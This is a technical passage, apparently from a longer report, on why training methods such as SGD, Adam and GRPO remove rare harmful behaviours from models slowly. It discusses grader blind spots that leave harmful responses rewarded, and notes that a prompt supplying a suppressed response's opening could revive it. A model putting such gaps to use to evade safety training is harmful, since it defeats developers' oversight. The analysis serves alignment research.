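The slope on the rare inputs may be as steep as on any others, but in the total gradient it is multiplied by their frequency, p. Training in random batches does not change this on average. With batches of 1,000, a one-in-a-million input appears in about one batch in 1,000, and it has a weight of one thousandth in that batch's average.

### How fast an unwanted component shrinks

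Let w be the strength of some unwanted component of the model, such as a connection that produces dangerous answers to a rare kind of question. Suppose that common inputs do not use this component at all, so only the rare inputs correct it. Close to the ideal value w = 0, the extra loss on a rare input is about ½hw², where the curvature h states how quickly the slope steepens as w moves away from zero. The slope on a rare input is then hw, and the slope of the average loss is phw. One training step with learning rate η gives

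new w = w − η · phw = (1 − ηph) · w

Every step multiplies w by the same factor, so after t steps

w(t) = (1 − ηph)^t · w(0)

This is very close to e^(−ηpht) · w(0) when ηph is small. Runs with random batches vary, but their average follows the same formula. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) derive the formula for h = 1 in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*.

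The table shows the result for ηh = 0.5 after 100,000 steps, with batches of 1,000 examples.

| Exposure frequency p | Times the input appears | Share of w left | Share of extra loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 95% | 90% |

In the last row, the model trains on the input 100 times but hardly changes. Each time, the input is one example among 1,000, and the step shrinks w by only 0.05 per cent.

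The formula describes w, but the probability of the behaviour can fall even more slowly when the loss is a logarithm. The formula also covers common behaviours that barely raise the loss, for which h is small instead of p.

### The time limit

The learning rate cannot be raised far enough to remove a rare component quickly, because the same rate applies to everything else the model learns. If every input corrects a component, then p = 1 and each step multiplies that component by 1 − ηh. In the example, ηh = 0.5, so such a component halves at each step. Above ηh = 1 each step overshoots zero, and above ηh = 2 it leaves the component further from zero than before, so the error grows until training breaks down. The learning rate can therefore rise by less than a factor of four. Even at four times the original rate, 82 per cent of the one-in-a-million component would remain.

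Training has made substantial progress against a component once the exponent ηphT reaches about 1, where T is the total number of steps. Solving for p gives the time limit:

p ≈ 1 / (ηhT)

This is the exposure frequency below which training ends before the weak gradient has shrunk w to 37 per cent of its initial size. In the example it is 1 in 50,000. Doubling the number of training steps halves the limit. The one-in-a-million component would need 2 million steps to shrink to 37 per cent and about 9 million to shrink to 1 per cent. If rare and common inputs have similar curvature, ηh must stay below 2, so no learning rate can bring the limit below about 1/(2T).

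The limit depends on the number of steps, not the amount of data. If developers double the batch size but train on the same data, the number of steps halves and the limit doubles, unless they can raise the learning rate to compensate.

### Rare words and rare image classes

Text is a good test of the formula because word frequencies vary widely. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word is a hundred times rarer than the most common one. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each made up about 10 per cent of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into steps) that most language model developers use, made progress on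 all of them.

Rare words may also be harder to predict, so the researchers ran a test in which rarity was the main difference between classes. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with about 5,000 examples in each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of five examples each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a "barcode" in the corner to mark the class. Half the data now belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the originals. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. On the original MNIST, both methods reduced the loss to zero.

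These image experiments used the whole dataset for every training step, so random batches added no noise to the gradient. The slowdown can therefore occur without gradient noise, which the formula does not assume either.

Kunstner and colleagues also report an exception. Gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast when all the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they share almost no features. This makes sense if p counts every input that corrects the same component. When examples share no features, each corrects only its own component, so all are equally rare and the learning rate can be much higher. So p should be the frequency of all inputs that share a relevant feature, which may be far higher than the frequency of the exact situation in which the behaviour does harm.

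Kunstner and Bach (2025) made the link to frequency more exact in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. They analysed a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a squared loss whose curvatures equal the token frequencies. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes sign descent about 100 times faster at the vocabulary sizes in common use. This advantage reverses if token frequencies fall off much faster than they do in text.

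The learning rate can be raised further than the early results suggested. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SGD's learning rate had to stay low because gradients were very uneven between tokens and sometimes spiked. In a model with 130 million parameters, training diverged at rates above about 0.5. When gradients were clipped, or capped at a maximum size, SGD tolerated rates of 100 to 300. In a model with a billion parameters, clipping reduced SGD's disadvantage in loss relative to Adam from more than 50 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. The result supports the explanation that large gradients hold back the small ones, but it also means developers can reduce this effect. The 3.5 per cent is an average over all tokens, so it does not show how much the rarest ones gained.

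### How Adam enlarges small gradients

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. For a parameter with gradient g, it updates two running averages at every step. With the default settings, and leaving out a correction for early training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is:

m = 0.9 · (old m) + 0.1 · g

v = 0.999 · (old v) + 0.001 · g²

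new θ = θ − η · m / √v

Here m averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps, and v averages its square over roughly the last 1,000. If every gradient for a parameter were a million times smaller, m and √v would both shrink by the same factor, and the step would stay the same. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient entirely and moves each parameter by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

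When each step uses all the data, this removes the factor p. Kunstner and colleagues proved this for sign descent in a simplified problem where each class has its own input feature. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class of frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where t is training time. Under sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π. They acknowledge that the problem favours sign descent because the input features line up with the parameters.

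With batches, the gradient from a rare input is zero on most steps and large on a few. Suppose only the rare input uses a certain parameter, and the input appears for the first time in a long while. At that step m = 0.1g and √v = √0.001 · |g| ≈ 0.032|g|, so the parameter moves by 0.1/0.032, or about 3.2 learning rates. Kingma and Ba give this figure as the largest possible single step. Adam then continues to update the parameter between nonzero gradients (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, 2026). Each further step is about 0.90 times the one before, because m fades by a factor of 0.9 and √v hardly fades at all. The total movement is 3.2/(1 − 0.90), or about 32 learning rates.

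This total doesn't depend on p or the size of g, but the number of exposures does depend on p. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million input appears about once every 1,000 steps. The previous exposure has not completely faded from v by then, so each exposure moves the parameter by about 25 learning rates, or 2,500 learning rates over the whole run. A parameter that every batch pushes in the same direction moves by about 100,000 learning rates. The rare input's parameter moves about a fortieth as far, whereas under SGD it would move a millionth as far if the gradient per example were the same.

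Kingma and Ba tested a case of this kind by training a simple classifier on film reviews, with one parameter for each of the 10,000 most frequent words. Most of these words are absent from any given review. Adam converged as fast as AdaGrad, an older method designed for sparse data, and both outperformed SGD by a large margin.

The gain depends on Adam's settings. Glentis and colleagues treat 0.95, rather than 0.999, as the standard β₂ for language models, so v averages squared gradients over only about 20 steps. A single exposure then moves the parameter by 0.45 times the learning rate on that step and by about 6 times the learning rate in total.

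### Parameters that common inputs also use

Most of this advantage disappears if common inputs use the same parameter, because their gradients keep √v near a typical size G however rare the rare input is. When the rare input adds a gradient g to one batch, m rises by 0.1g and then decays, and the resulting steps move the parameter by a total of g/G times the learning rate. If g is a hundredth of G, one exposure moves the parameter by 0.01 times the learning rate instead of 32 times. Adam then acts on the rare input like SGD with a learning rate of η/G, so the input's average effect per training step is again proportional to p.

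Parameters that only a rare input uses appear to be uncommon. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and found that about 99 per cent of the parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step. A nonzero gradient can still be tiny, so some of these parameters may matter mainly for rare inputs, but few receive no gradient at all between appearances of a rare input.

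Rounding may be another obstacle. In the same measurements, about 99 per cent of parameters in the 16-bit copy of the model, which performs the calculations, did not change from one step to the next because the updates were too small. Training normally also keeps a more precise copy in which small updates add up, so rounding delays weak corrections without erasing them.

Other optimisers may handle shared parameters better. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights together instead of treating each parameter separately. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses a one-layer model that stores associations, some much rarer than others. In this model, Muon learns rare and common associations evenly however they are represented, while Adam's errors can differ greatly between associations, depending on the representation.

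Adam can make learning from rare inputs slower and less accurate. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (Kim, 2026) shows that a single large gradient stays in v for many steps and can slow progress by making those steps smaller. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) describes a lasting error. The gradient pushes a rare token's probability down slightly on most steps, when the token is not the right answer, and up strongly on the few steps when it is. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each push by √v, which is largest just after the token appears and shrinks until it next appears. This weakens the rare upward pushes relative to the frequent downward ones, so the probability settles too low.

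The size of the error depends mainly on the ratio of the average gap between appearances to the number of steps over which v averages. Kar calculated the error for a token that appears at regular intervals, using RMSProp, which is similar to Adam but lacks the average m. The token ends up with 77 per cent of its true frequency when the ratio is 1, and with 3 per cent when the ratio is 10. A smaller learning rate does not change these figures.

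Kar then trained a small language model on artificial data whose true frequencies were known. With Adam at the 0.95 setting, the model typically gave the rarest tokens about a fifteenth of their true probability. At 0.999 the error almost vanished. Pre-training uses batches of millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens would have a ratio above 1. The smaller batches used in fine-tuning could affect many more. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models.

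The mechanism is not specific to tokens. If common inputs push a parameter slightly towards a harmful behaviour, and rare inputs push it strongly back, Adam could settle at a more harmful value than SGD would, and further training would not help. Nobody appears to have tested this on harmful behaviour.

### Sign-based descent with noisy batches

*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives a theory of how far sign-based methods help when training uses random batches. It studies a regression problem with many independent directions, some with much lower curvature than others. When the noise in a batch gradient is larger than the true gradient, the batch gradient's sign is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and the size of this advantage is proportional to the true gradient divided by the noise.

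For a component that only rare inputs correct, the true gradient is proportional to p. The variance of the noise is also proportional to p, so the typical size of the noise is proportional to √p, and the ratio of gradient to noise is proportional to √p as well. Training therefore corrects behaviour on an input that is 100 times rarer about 10 times more slowly, compared with 100 times more slowly under SGD. In the general result, the square root of the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) replaces the Hessian.

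This works only if the noise in each direction grows and shrinks with the curvature, and the directions line up with individual parameters. When Wang and colleagues made the noise equal in all directions, or rotated the features so that each one involved many parameters, sign descent lost much of its advantage. Shared parameters break the first condition, because the noise then comes from common inputs and no longer shrinks as p falls.

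Sign descent takes equally large steps in every direction, even where the gradient is mostly noise, and the effects of past noise fade more slowly than under SGD. Random updates could therefore outweigh a weak correction.

Wang and colleagues checked their formula on a language model of about 100 million parameters. They fitted it to training runs with batch sizes of 64 and 128, and it then accurately predicted the loss at 256 for both sign descent and Adam. This supports the theory's account of average loss but does not directly test the square-root rule for rare inputs. The theory also models the noise as Gaussian, whereas a very rare input supplies no gradient in most batches, so √p is best read as a rough guide.

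### Majority and minority groups

In the cases so far, the unwanted component has mostly had no effect on the loss on common inputs. Often, though, that loss will be lower at some particular value of the component. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied this situation by dividing the training data into a large majority and a small minority. They compared the solution that training reaches on all the data with the "stereotypical predictor", the solution it would reach without the minority.

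They proved that, under certain conditions, the two solutions come in close pairs, at most 4τ/δ apart. Here τ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature that the minority contributes to the loss, and δ is a lower bound on the curvature that the majority contributes. Since the minority's contribution is proportional to its share of the data, a smaller minority has less influence on where training ends up.

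One parameter is enough to see why. Suppose that common inputs favour w = a with curvature k, and rare inputs favour w = 0 with curvature h. When p is small, the average loss is lowest at about

w = a · k / (k + ph)

If k is a thousandth of h and p is one in a million, w remains at 99.9 per cent of a, however long training lasts. The loss on a common input is a thousand times less sensitive to w than the loss on a rare input, but common inputs are a million times more numerous. The time limit therefore applies only if k is smaller than ph. If k is larger, the average loss is lowest when most of the unwanted component remains.

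Bachoc and colleagues also derived a minimum for the extra time training takes to get from the stereotypical predictor to the full solution, and measured the delay in several experiments. In one, they reduced a class of the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 5,000 examples to 50, about 0.1 per cent of the total. A standard network, ResNet-18, misclassified almost all of these 50 training images for about 60 passes through the data. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90 per cent accuracy on them as to reach 90 per cent overall.

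The extra time depended on more than rarity. It was 416 per cent of the original training time on census data where high-income women made up 3 per cent of the training set, but only 45 per cent on satellite images where 3 per cent were bluish. Larger models also seem to need less extra time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it ranged from 450 per cent for the smallest network to 145 per cent for the largest.

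Another experiment started with the stereotypical predictor and continued training it on all the data, of which the minority made up about 3 per cent. The model took 469 passes to reach the full solution, although its parameters changed by only about 0.6 per cent of their overall size. So two models can have nearly identical parameters and still treat a minority of inputs differently.

### Outliers that dominate training

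Some rare inputs strongly influence training. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on every image. At each step they selected the images whose loss had changed most. These tended to form pairs of small groups that shared a striking feature but had gradients pointing in opposite directions.

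For example, many images with a bright blue sky show planes, but some show other things. One training step makes the model more likely to answer "plane" whenever it sees sky, which lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images. The next step does the reverse. The swings grow until the loss on these few images is large enough to make the overall loss spike. The researchers found the same pattern in other image models and in language models. In one language-model example, the two groups differed in whether punctuation came before or after a closing quotation mark.

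This is consistent with the decay formula, which depends on the product of p and h. The outliers had much steeper gradients and higher curvature than random examples. An input with 10,000 times the usual curvature has the same influence on w as an input with the usual curvature that is 10,000 times more common. If h is high enough, rare inputs can even limit the learning rate and so slow down the learning of everything else.

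The swings may also help to remove unwanted features. When Rosenfeld and Risteski prevented the swings by using a very small learning rate, the model's response to the outliers' features kept growing. With a normal learning rate, the response began to decline slowly once the swings had started. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the group that a feature hurts has the larger gradient, which pushes the model to rely on that feature less.

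Training could correct a rare harmful behaviour quickly in this way if the behaviour caused very large losses. But the researchers found their outliers by looking for the largest changes in loss, and these would not include a dangerous answer whose loss is nearly the same as a safe one's.

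## Rarely sampled behaviours in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces itself, so a harmful behaviour can be rare either because its input seldom comes up or because the model seldom responds harmfully to a common input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a common question once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 attempts contain nothing to penalise. This second kind of rarity gets worse as training succeeds, because each penalty makes the harmful response rarer and leaves fewer chances to penalise it again.

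### Policy, reward and policy gradient

A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The reward is the grader's score. Policy gradient methods make a sampled response more probable if its reward is above average and less probable if it is below. The difference between the reward and the average is called the advantage.

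Language models calculate a score, or logit, for each option and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple policy with a separate logit for every action in every situation. In a one-step task, the slope of the average reward with respect to a logit is the frequency of the situation, times the probability of the action, times the action's advantage. These three factors closely match p, q and Δ in the loss contribution.

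### The q² law

Suppose that an input has frequency p and the model has two possible responses, a good one with reward 0 and a bad one with reward −c. The bad response has probability q. A single number z, the log-odds of the bad response, describes the policy:

z = ln(q / (1 − q))

The average reward is −pcq. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the slope of the average reward is −pcq(1 − q). One training step with learning rate η adds η times this slope to z, and q changes by

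−ηcp · q²(1 − q)² ≈ −ηcp · q²

when q is small. One factor of q is there because the model rarely gives the bad response and so rarely receives the penalty. The other comes from the softmax, since a given change in log-odds moves a small probability by only a small amount. The solution is

1/q(t) = 1/q(0) + ηcpt

After long training, q(t) is about 1/(ηcpt), so halving q takes as many more steps as all the training so far. The unwanted component w in the previous section shrank exponentially because its ideal value was zero, a finite distance away, whereas the ideal value of z is minus infinity.

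The same formula keeps the behaviour's loss contribution, here pqc, below 1/(ηt) after t steps, however rare or costly the behaviour is. But a behaviour whose contribution started far below that limit has hardly changed. In this model, training substantially reduces a behaviour only after about 1/(ηL₀) steps, where L₀ is its initial loss contribution.

Mei and colleagues proved that the 1/t rate holds more generally. Even with exact gradients, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster at learning rates up to 1. The starting probabilities also matter. In one example, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst began with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the second best at 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two probabilities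 were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. These results assume that each action has a separate logit. A language model's responses share parameters, so training on one response can speed up or slow down the removal of another.

Supervised training on good responses follows the same law. The loss is −ln(1 − q), its slope with respect to z is q, and the change in q per step is about −ηp · q². Every supervised example of the input lowers z by about ηq, while reinforcement learning lowers z by about ηc on a fraction q of the samples and doesn't change it on the rest. If c = 1, the average change in z is the same, but under reinforcement learning the actual change depends much more on which responses happen to be sampled.

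### Seven penalties in ten million episodes

An episode here is one prompt and one response. Suppose p = 0.001, ηc = 1, and training has to reduce q from 0.1 to 0.0001. Each penalty lowers z by about 1, which divides q by about 2.7. Seven penalties divide q by about 1,100, which is enough.

The difficulty is waiting for them. The chance of a penalty in any one episode is pq, so the expected wait is 1/(pq), or 10,000 episodes at the start and 10 million by the end. The formula for q(t) gives these totals:

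| Fall in q | Expected penalties | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 2.3 | 90,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 2.3 | 900,000 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 2.3 | 9,000,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the behaviour's frequency takes the same number of penalties but ten times as many episodes as the one before. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training, used 76,800 responses in each training run, so ten million episodes would be about 130 such runs.

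### Why selection removes a harmful allele faster

Selection with coefficient s changes the frequency x of an allele (one version of a gene) by about s · x(1 − x) per generation, so a rare harmful allele declines exponentially when selection outweighs drift. This is a case of the replicator equation, in which each type grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare this equation with softmax policy gradient and find that softmax policy gradient has an extra factor, the action's own probability. This factor greatly slows the decline of rare actions. With s = −0.001, an allele falls from a frequency of 0.1 to 0.0001 in about 7,000 generations, while the policy in the example above needs 10 million episodes. These totals are not directly comparable, since a generation exposes every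 carrier in the population to selection and an episode tests only one response. The shapes of the two curves still differ, because each carrier that selection removes lowers the allele's frequency by the same amount, whereas each penalty lowers q by an amount proportional to q.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guessing game. The learner could guess heads, guess tails or forfeit, which always lost. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After the switch, policy gradient was slow to move to tails, which it had become unlikely to choose, and slow to stop forfeiting. Its total shortfall compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, stayed constant.

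Their remedy leaves the softmax out of the gradient calculation, which removes the extra factor. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reaches the replicator equation through the natural gradient instead, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. But if training uses only sampled responses, it still can't penalise the bad response until that response is sampled. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the remedy must then divide each reward by the probability of the sampled action, which makes updates more variable. At q = 0.0001, a penalty would be multiplied by 10,000 but would occur, on average, only once in 10,000 samples.

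### Several samples per prompt

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no gradient. If each response has a probability q = 0.0001 of being bad, a group of 8 contains a bad response 0.08 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 0.64 per cent of the time. Larger groups reduce the number of training steps before a bad response appears, but not the number of responses the model has to generate.

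Developers also tend to use the extra samples on harder problems. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for mathematics exams, used groups of 8 samples for easy problems and up to 64 for problems the model usually failed, and removed trivial problems. In safety training, this policy would give the fewest samples to prompts that the model almost always handles well, or remove them.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards strengthens the penalty on bad responses as they become rarer, because rewards then vary less. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that with a perfect grader, the share of bad responses shrinks like 1/t² over training time t, instead of 1/t. If the grader sometimes rejects good responses, rewards keep varying even when bad responses are rare, and the rate returns to 1/t.

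That calculation uses the true standard deviation, which cannot be measured from a small group. One bad response in a group of 8 has an advantage of about −2.6, however small q is, so the q² law applies again once q is well below one in eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports the same weakness in practice. From each of two mathematics datasets, it took 50 prompts on which the model had given exactly one wrong answer in 8, and sampled 128 answers to each prompt. The true error rate appeared to be below one in eight on 12 prompts from one dataset and 21 from the other, so the penalty for the wrong answer in the group of 8 had been too weak.

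The division also cancels out the size of the penalty. The advantage is still −2.6 if the bad response is a hundred times more harmful, as long as the other seven receive equal rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that some variants of GRPO leave out the division and so preserve the difference in severity.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how often a model samples improbable options. In the two-response model, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. At T = 0.6, a response with q = 0.0001 appears about once in 4.6 million samples, about 460 times less often than at T = 1. If developers train at the lower temperature and users sample at the higher one, some responses that users see will rarely appear in training. *Aryabhata* raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 over the course of training. Temperatures above 1 would produce rare responses even more often,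 but also more nonsense. Language models apply temperature to each token, so the effect on a whole response depends on how many improbable tokens it contains.

### How low-probability responses change in practice

When a rare response is rewarded, its frequency should follow the q² law in reverse, growing slowly at first. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models only when they produced a certain film quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.52 per cent of the time reached 99.9 per cent, while one that began at 0.48 per cent reached 10 per cent and one that began at 0.31 per cent reached only 0.71 per cent. Models that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples did not learn it. The models differed in size as well as in starting probability, so the figures do not test the exact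 law, but the direction is as expected.

Partial credit for similar text raised the second model to nearly 50 per cent. Graded penalties might likewise help remove a rare harmful response by penalising milder versions that the model produces more often, but Clay and colleagues did not test removal.

Responses that training never samples can also lose probability, because raising the probability of others leaves less for them. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) tracked correct solutions that the original model rarely produced for mathematics problems. The solutions' average negative log-likelihood, which rises as they become less probable, increased by 0.19 with groups of 2 responses, by 0.68 with groups of 8 and by 0.52 with groups of 32. Responses in very small groups often receive equal rewards, so the model changes little. Groups of 8 often produce an update without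 including a rare solution, while larger groups are more likely to include one.

This side effect could suppress rare responses whether they are harmful or good. It may also leave the underlying ability in place. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that, in a number puzzle, reinforcement learning changed likelihoods 11 to 16 times more at the opening of a response than later on. The models mostly stopped starting certain solutions but could still complete them. If the same is true of harmful responses, an unusual prompt that supplies the opening could bring one back.

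### When the reward is wrong

The q² law assumes that the bad response receives a lower reward. If the grader overrates it by an amount b, the effective penalty falls from c to c − b. Training then removes the response more slowly if b is less than c, neither removes nor favours it if b equals c, and makes it more common if b is greater than c.

Rad and colleagues studied random grading errors in training a model to write code. The direction of learning depends on the share of good responses that the grader accepts minus the share of bad responses that it accepts. Random errors slow learning as this difference shrinks towards zero, where the grader is no better than chance, and reverse it when the difference is negative. The model solved 12.8 per cent of test problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8 per cent with no added errors, 18.6 per cent when the difference was 0.7,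 13.4 per cent when it was zero and 0.16 per cent when it was −0.1.

Systematic errors are more serious because a grader may be accurate on average and still approve one kind of harmful response every time. More training cannot directly remove these responses, so the total amount of harm cannot fall below the amount they cause.

Lee and colleagues measured how much harm remained in such a blind spot. Their main grader, a commercial model called Jev, estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Before they trained any models with it, Jev confidently approved 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. They then trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one minus Jev's estimate as the reward on harmful prompts, and had a second AI model look for harm that Jev had confidently approved.

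In the main run, this approved harm fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of responses to harmful prompts. It fell in all 11 runs with this type of reward, and the fall was significant in seven. But in most comparisons it became a larger share of the remaining harm, because training more quickly removed the harm that Jev recognised. The decline probably reflects both small differences in Jev's estimates and the effect of training on similar responses.

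The result was worse when the researchers turned Jev's estimate into a reward of 0 or 1. Approved harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, even though the models became more resistant to a standard set of attacks. The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. Under the 0-or-1 reward, this happened in 92 per cent of the groups of 8 responses to harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75 per cent under the graded reward.

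The absolute figures are probably too high. In an audit of two runs, human annotators reviewed confidently approved responses that the second model had flagged. They judged only about 13 per cent of them harmful, and often disagreed with each other. A stronger grader may not solve the problem. Of ten approved responses that the annotators labelled harmful, the more capable AI graders caught at most one.

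The effective penalty for an unsafe response also depends on how much reward the alternative earns. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI reward that gives a clearly unsafe response zero, however helpful it is. A safe but unhelpful response also earns little. If that is the model's best alternative, the reward only weakly favours it over the unsafe response.

### The pull towards a reference model

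Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This helps to keep its language fluent and discourages it from exploiting errors in the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the policy that best balances the two aims, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). In the two-response model, this means

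odds of the bad response = reference odds × e^(−c/β)

If the reference model gives the bad response 1 per cent of the time and the penalty c is five times β, the best policy still gives it about 0.007 per cent of the time, and further training does not lower this floor. The pull towards the reference model mainly preserves behaviours that the grader barely penalises, because the floor is negligible when the penalty is large compared with β. With β = 0.001 and a penalty of 1, the odds of the bad response fall by a factor of e^1000, and the slow 1/t decline matters far more than the floor. With the same β, if the grader scores the bad response only 0.002 below the good one, the best policy retains 14 per cent of the original odds.

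An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being less predictable, has a similar effect. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the policy converges exponentially instead of at a rate of 1/t, but the final policy still gives every action some probability, including the bad response.

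## Flat directions of the loss and the behaviours that can vary along them

A flat direction is a direction in parameter space along which the average training loss changes little or not at all. Training puts almost no pressure on behaviour that varies along such a direction. Rare inputs and rare responses produce nearly flat directions. A common behaviour can also vary along one if changing it barely affects the loss.

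### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Moving a distance d from a minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½ × eigenvalue × d².

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is

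L = ½(a + b)² + ½ · 0.001 · (a − b)²

The Hessian then has two diagonal entries of 1.001 and two off-diagonal entries of 0.999. Its eigenvalues are 2, for the direction in which a and b increase equally, and 0.002, for the direction in which one increases as much as the other decreases. Moving a distance of 1 from the minimum at a = b = 0 raises the loss by 1 in the first direction and by 0.001 in the second.

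Neither parameter is a flat direction by itself, since changing a alone by 1 raises the loss by about 0.5. Flat directions in real networks are usually combinations of parameters too, and can span many layers. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured the error from ignoring the curvature that links different layers of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. On average, it was 94 per cent of the quantity they were estimating.

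### What measured spectra look like

The spectrum is the full list of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, so researchers estimate the spectrum by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which they can do without computing the full matrix.

In trained networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero and a few are much larger. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews reports of this pattern across many architectures and datasets. In classifiers, the number of large eigenvalues roughly matches the number of classes. The near-zero eigenvalues remain even when training examples far outnumber parameters, so a shortage of data does not explain them. Arjevani attributes the pattern to symmetry. A slightly altered version of the network or the data has a Hessian with many eigenvalues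 that are exactly zero or exactly equal, and the real network's Hessian has approximately the same structure.

*Depth, Not Data* (2026) shows that in simple networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, the architecture can force eigenvalues of the Hessian to zero. If the inputs have d₀ components, the outputs have d₁, and the weight matrices have rank r (the number of independent directions they let through), the main part of the Hessian has (d₀ − r)(d₁ − r) zero eigenvalues. With 100 input components, 100 output components and a rank of 10, that is 8,100 zero eigenvalues, regardless of how common the inputs are.

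Gradients concentrate in the few directions of high curvature, according to work that *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cites. Training therefore moves a model mainly along those directions and much less along the many flat ones.

Granziol and Juarev extended these measurements to larger language models. In Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, some large eigenvalues were again isolated from the rest, and using 30 times as much data hardly changed the spectrum. They also examined an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, but this estimate is much rougher. They ran only ten steps of the algorithm, which yield at most ten points on the spectrum, and used a public text collection that may differ from the model's training data. Some of the eigenvalues were large and negative, so the model was not at a minimum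 of the loss on that text.

In a study of smaller language models, the eigenvalues followed a power law, declining smoothly with no gap between flat and curved directions. Whether a direction is flat enough to make a behaviour nearly neutral then depends on how long training lasts and how noisy the gradients are.

### How rarity makes a direction flat

Second derivatives average over inputs in the same way as slopes. Suppose a direction affects only inputs of exposure frequency p, and the loss on those inputs has curvature h along it. Then

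average curvature = p · h

The two-parameter example has this form if the loss on every input depends on a + b and the loss on one input in a thousand also depends on a − b. On those rare inputs the curvature along the flat direction is 2, so averaged over all inputs it is 0.002. The same product, ph, determines how fast gradient descent shrinks an unwanted component.

Kunstner and colleagues derived a similar relation for a simple classifier with separate parameters for each class. The curvature is the same for every class at the start of training. Once the model has learned to recognise the classes, the curvature for each class is roughly proportional to that class's frequency times P(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to the right answer. So the flatness develops during training and increases further as the model becomes confident.

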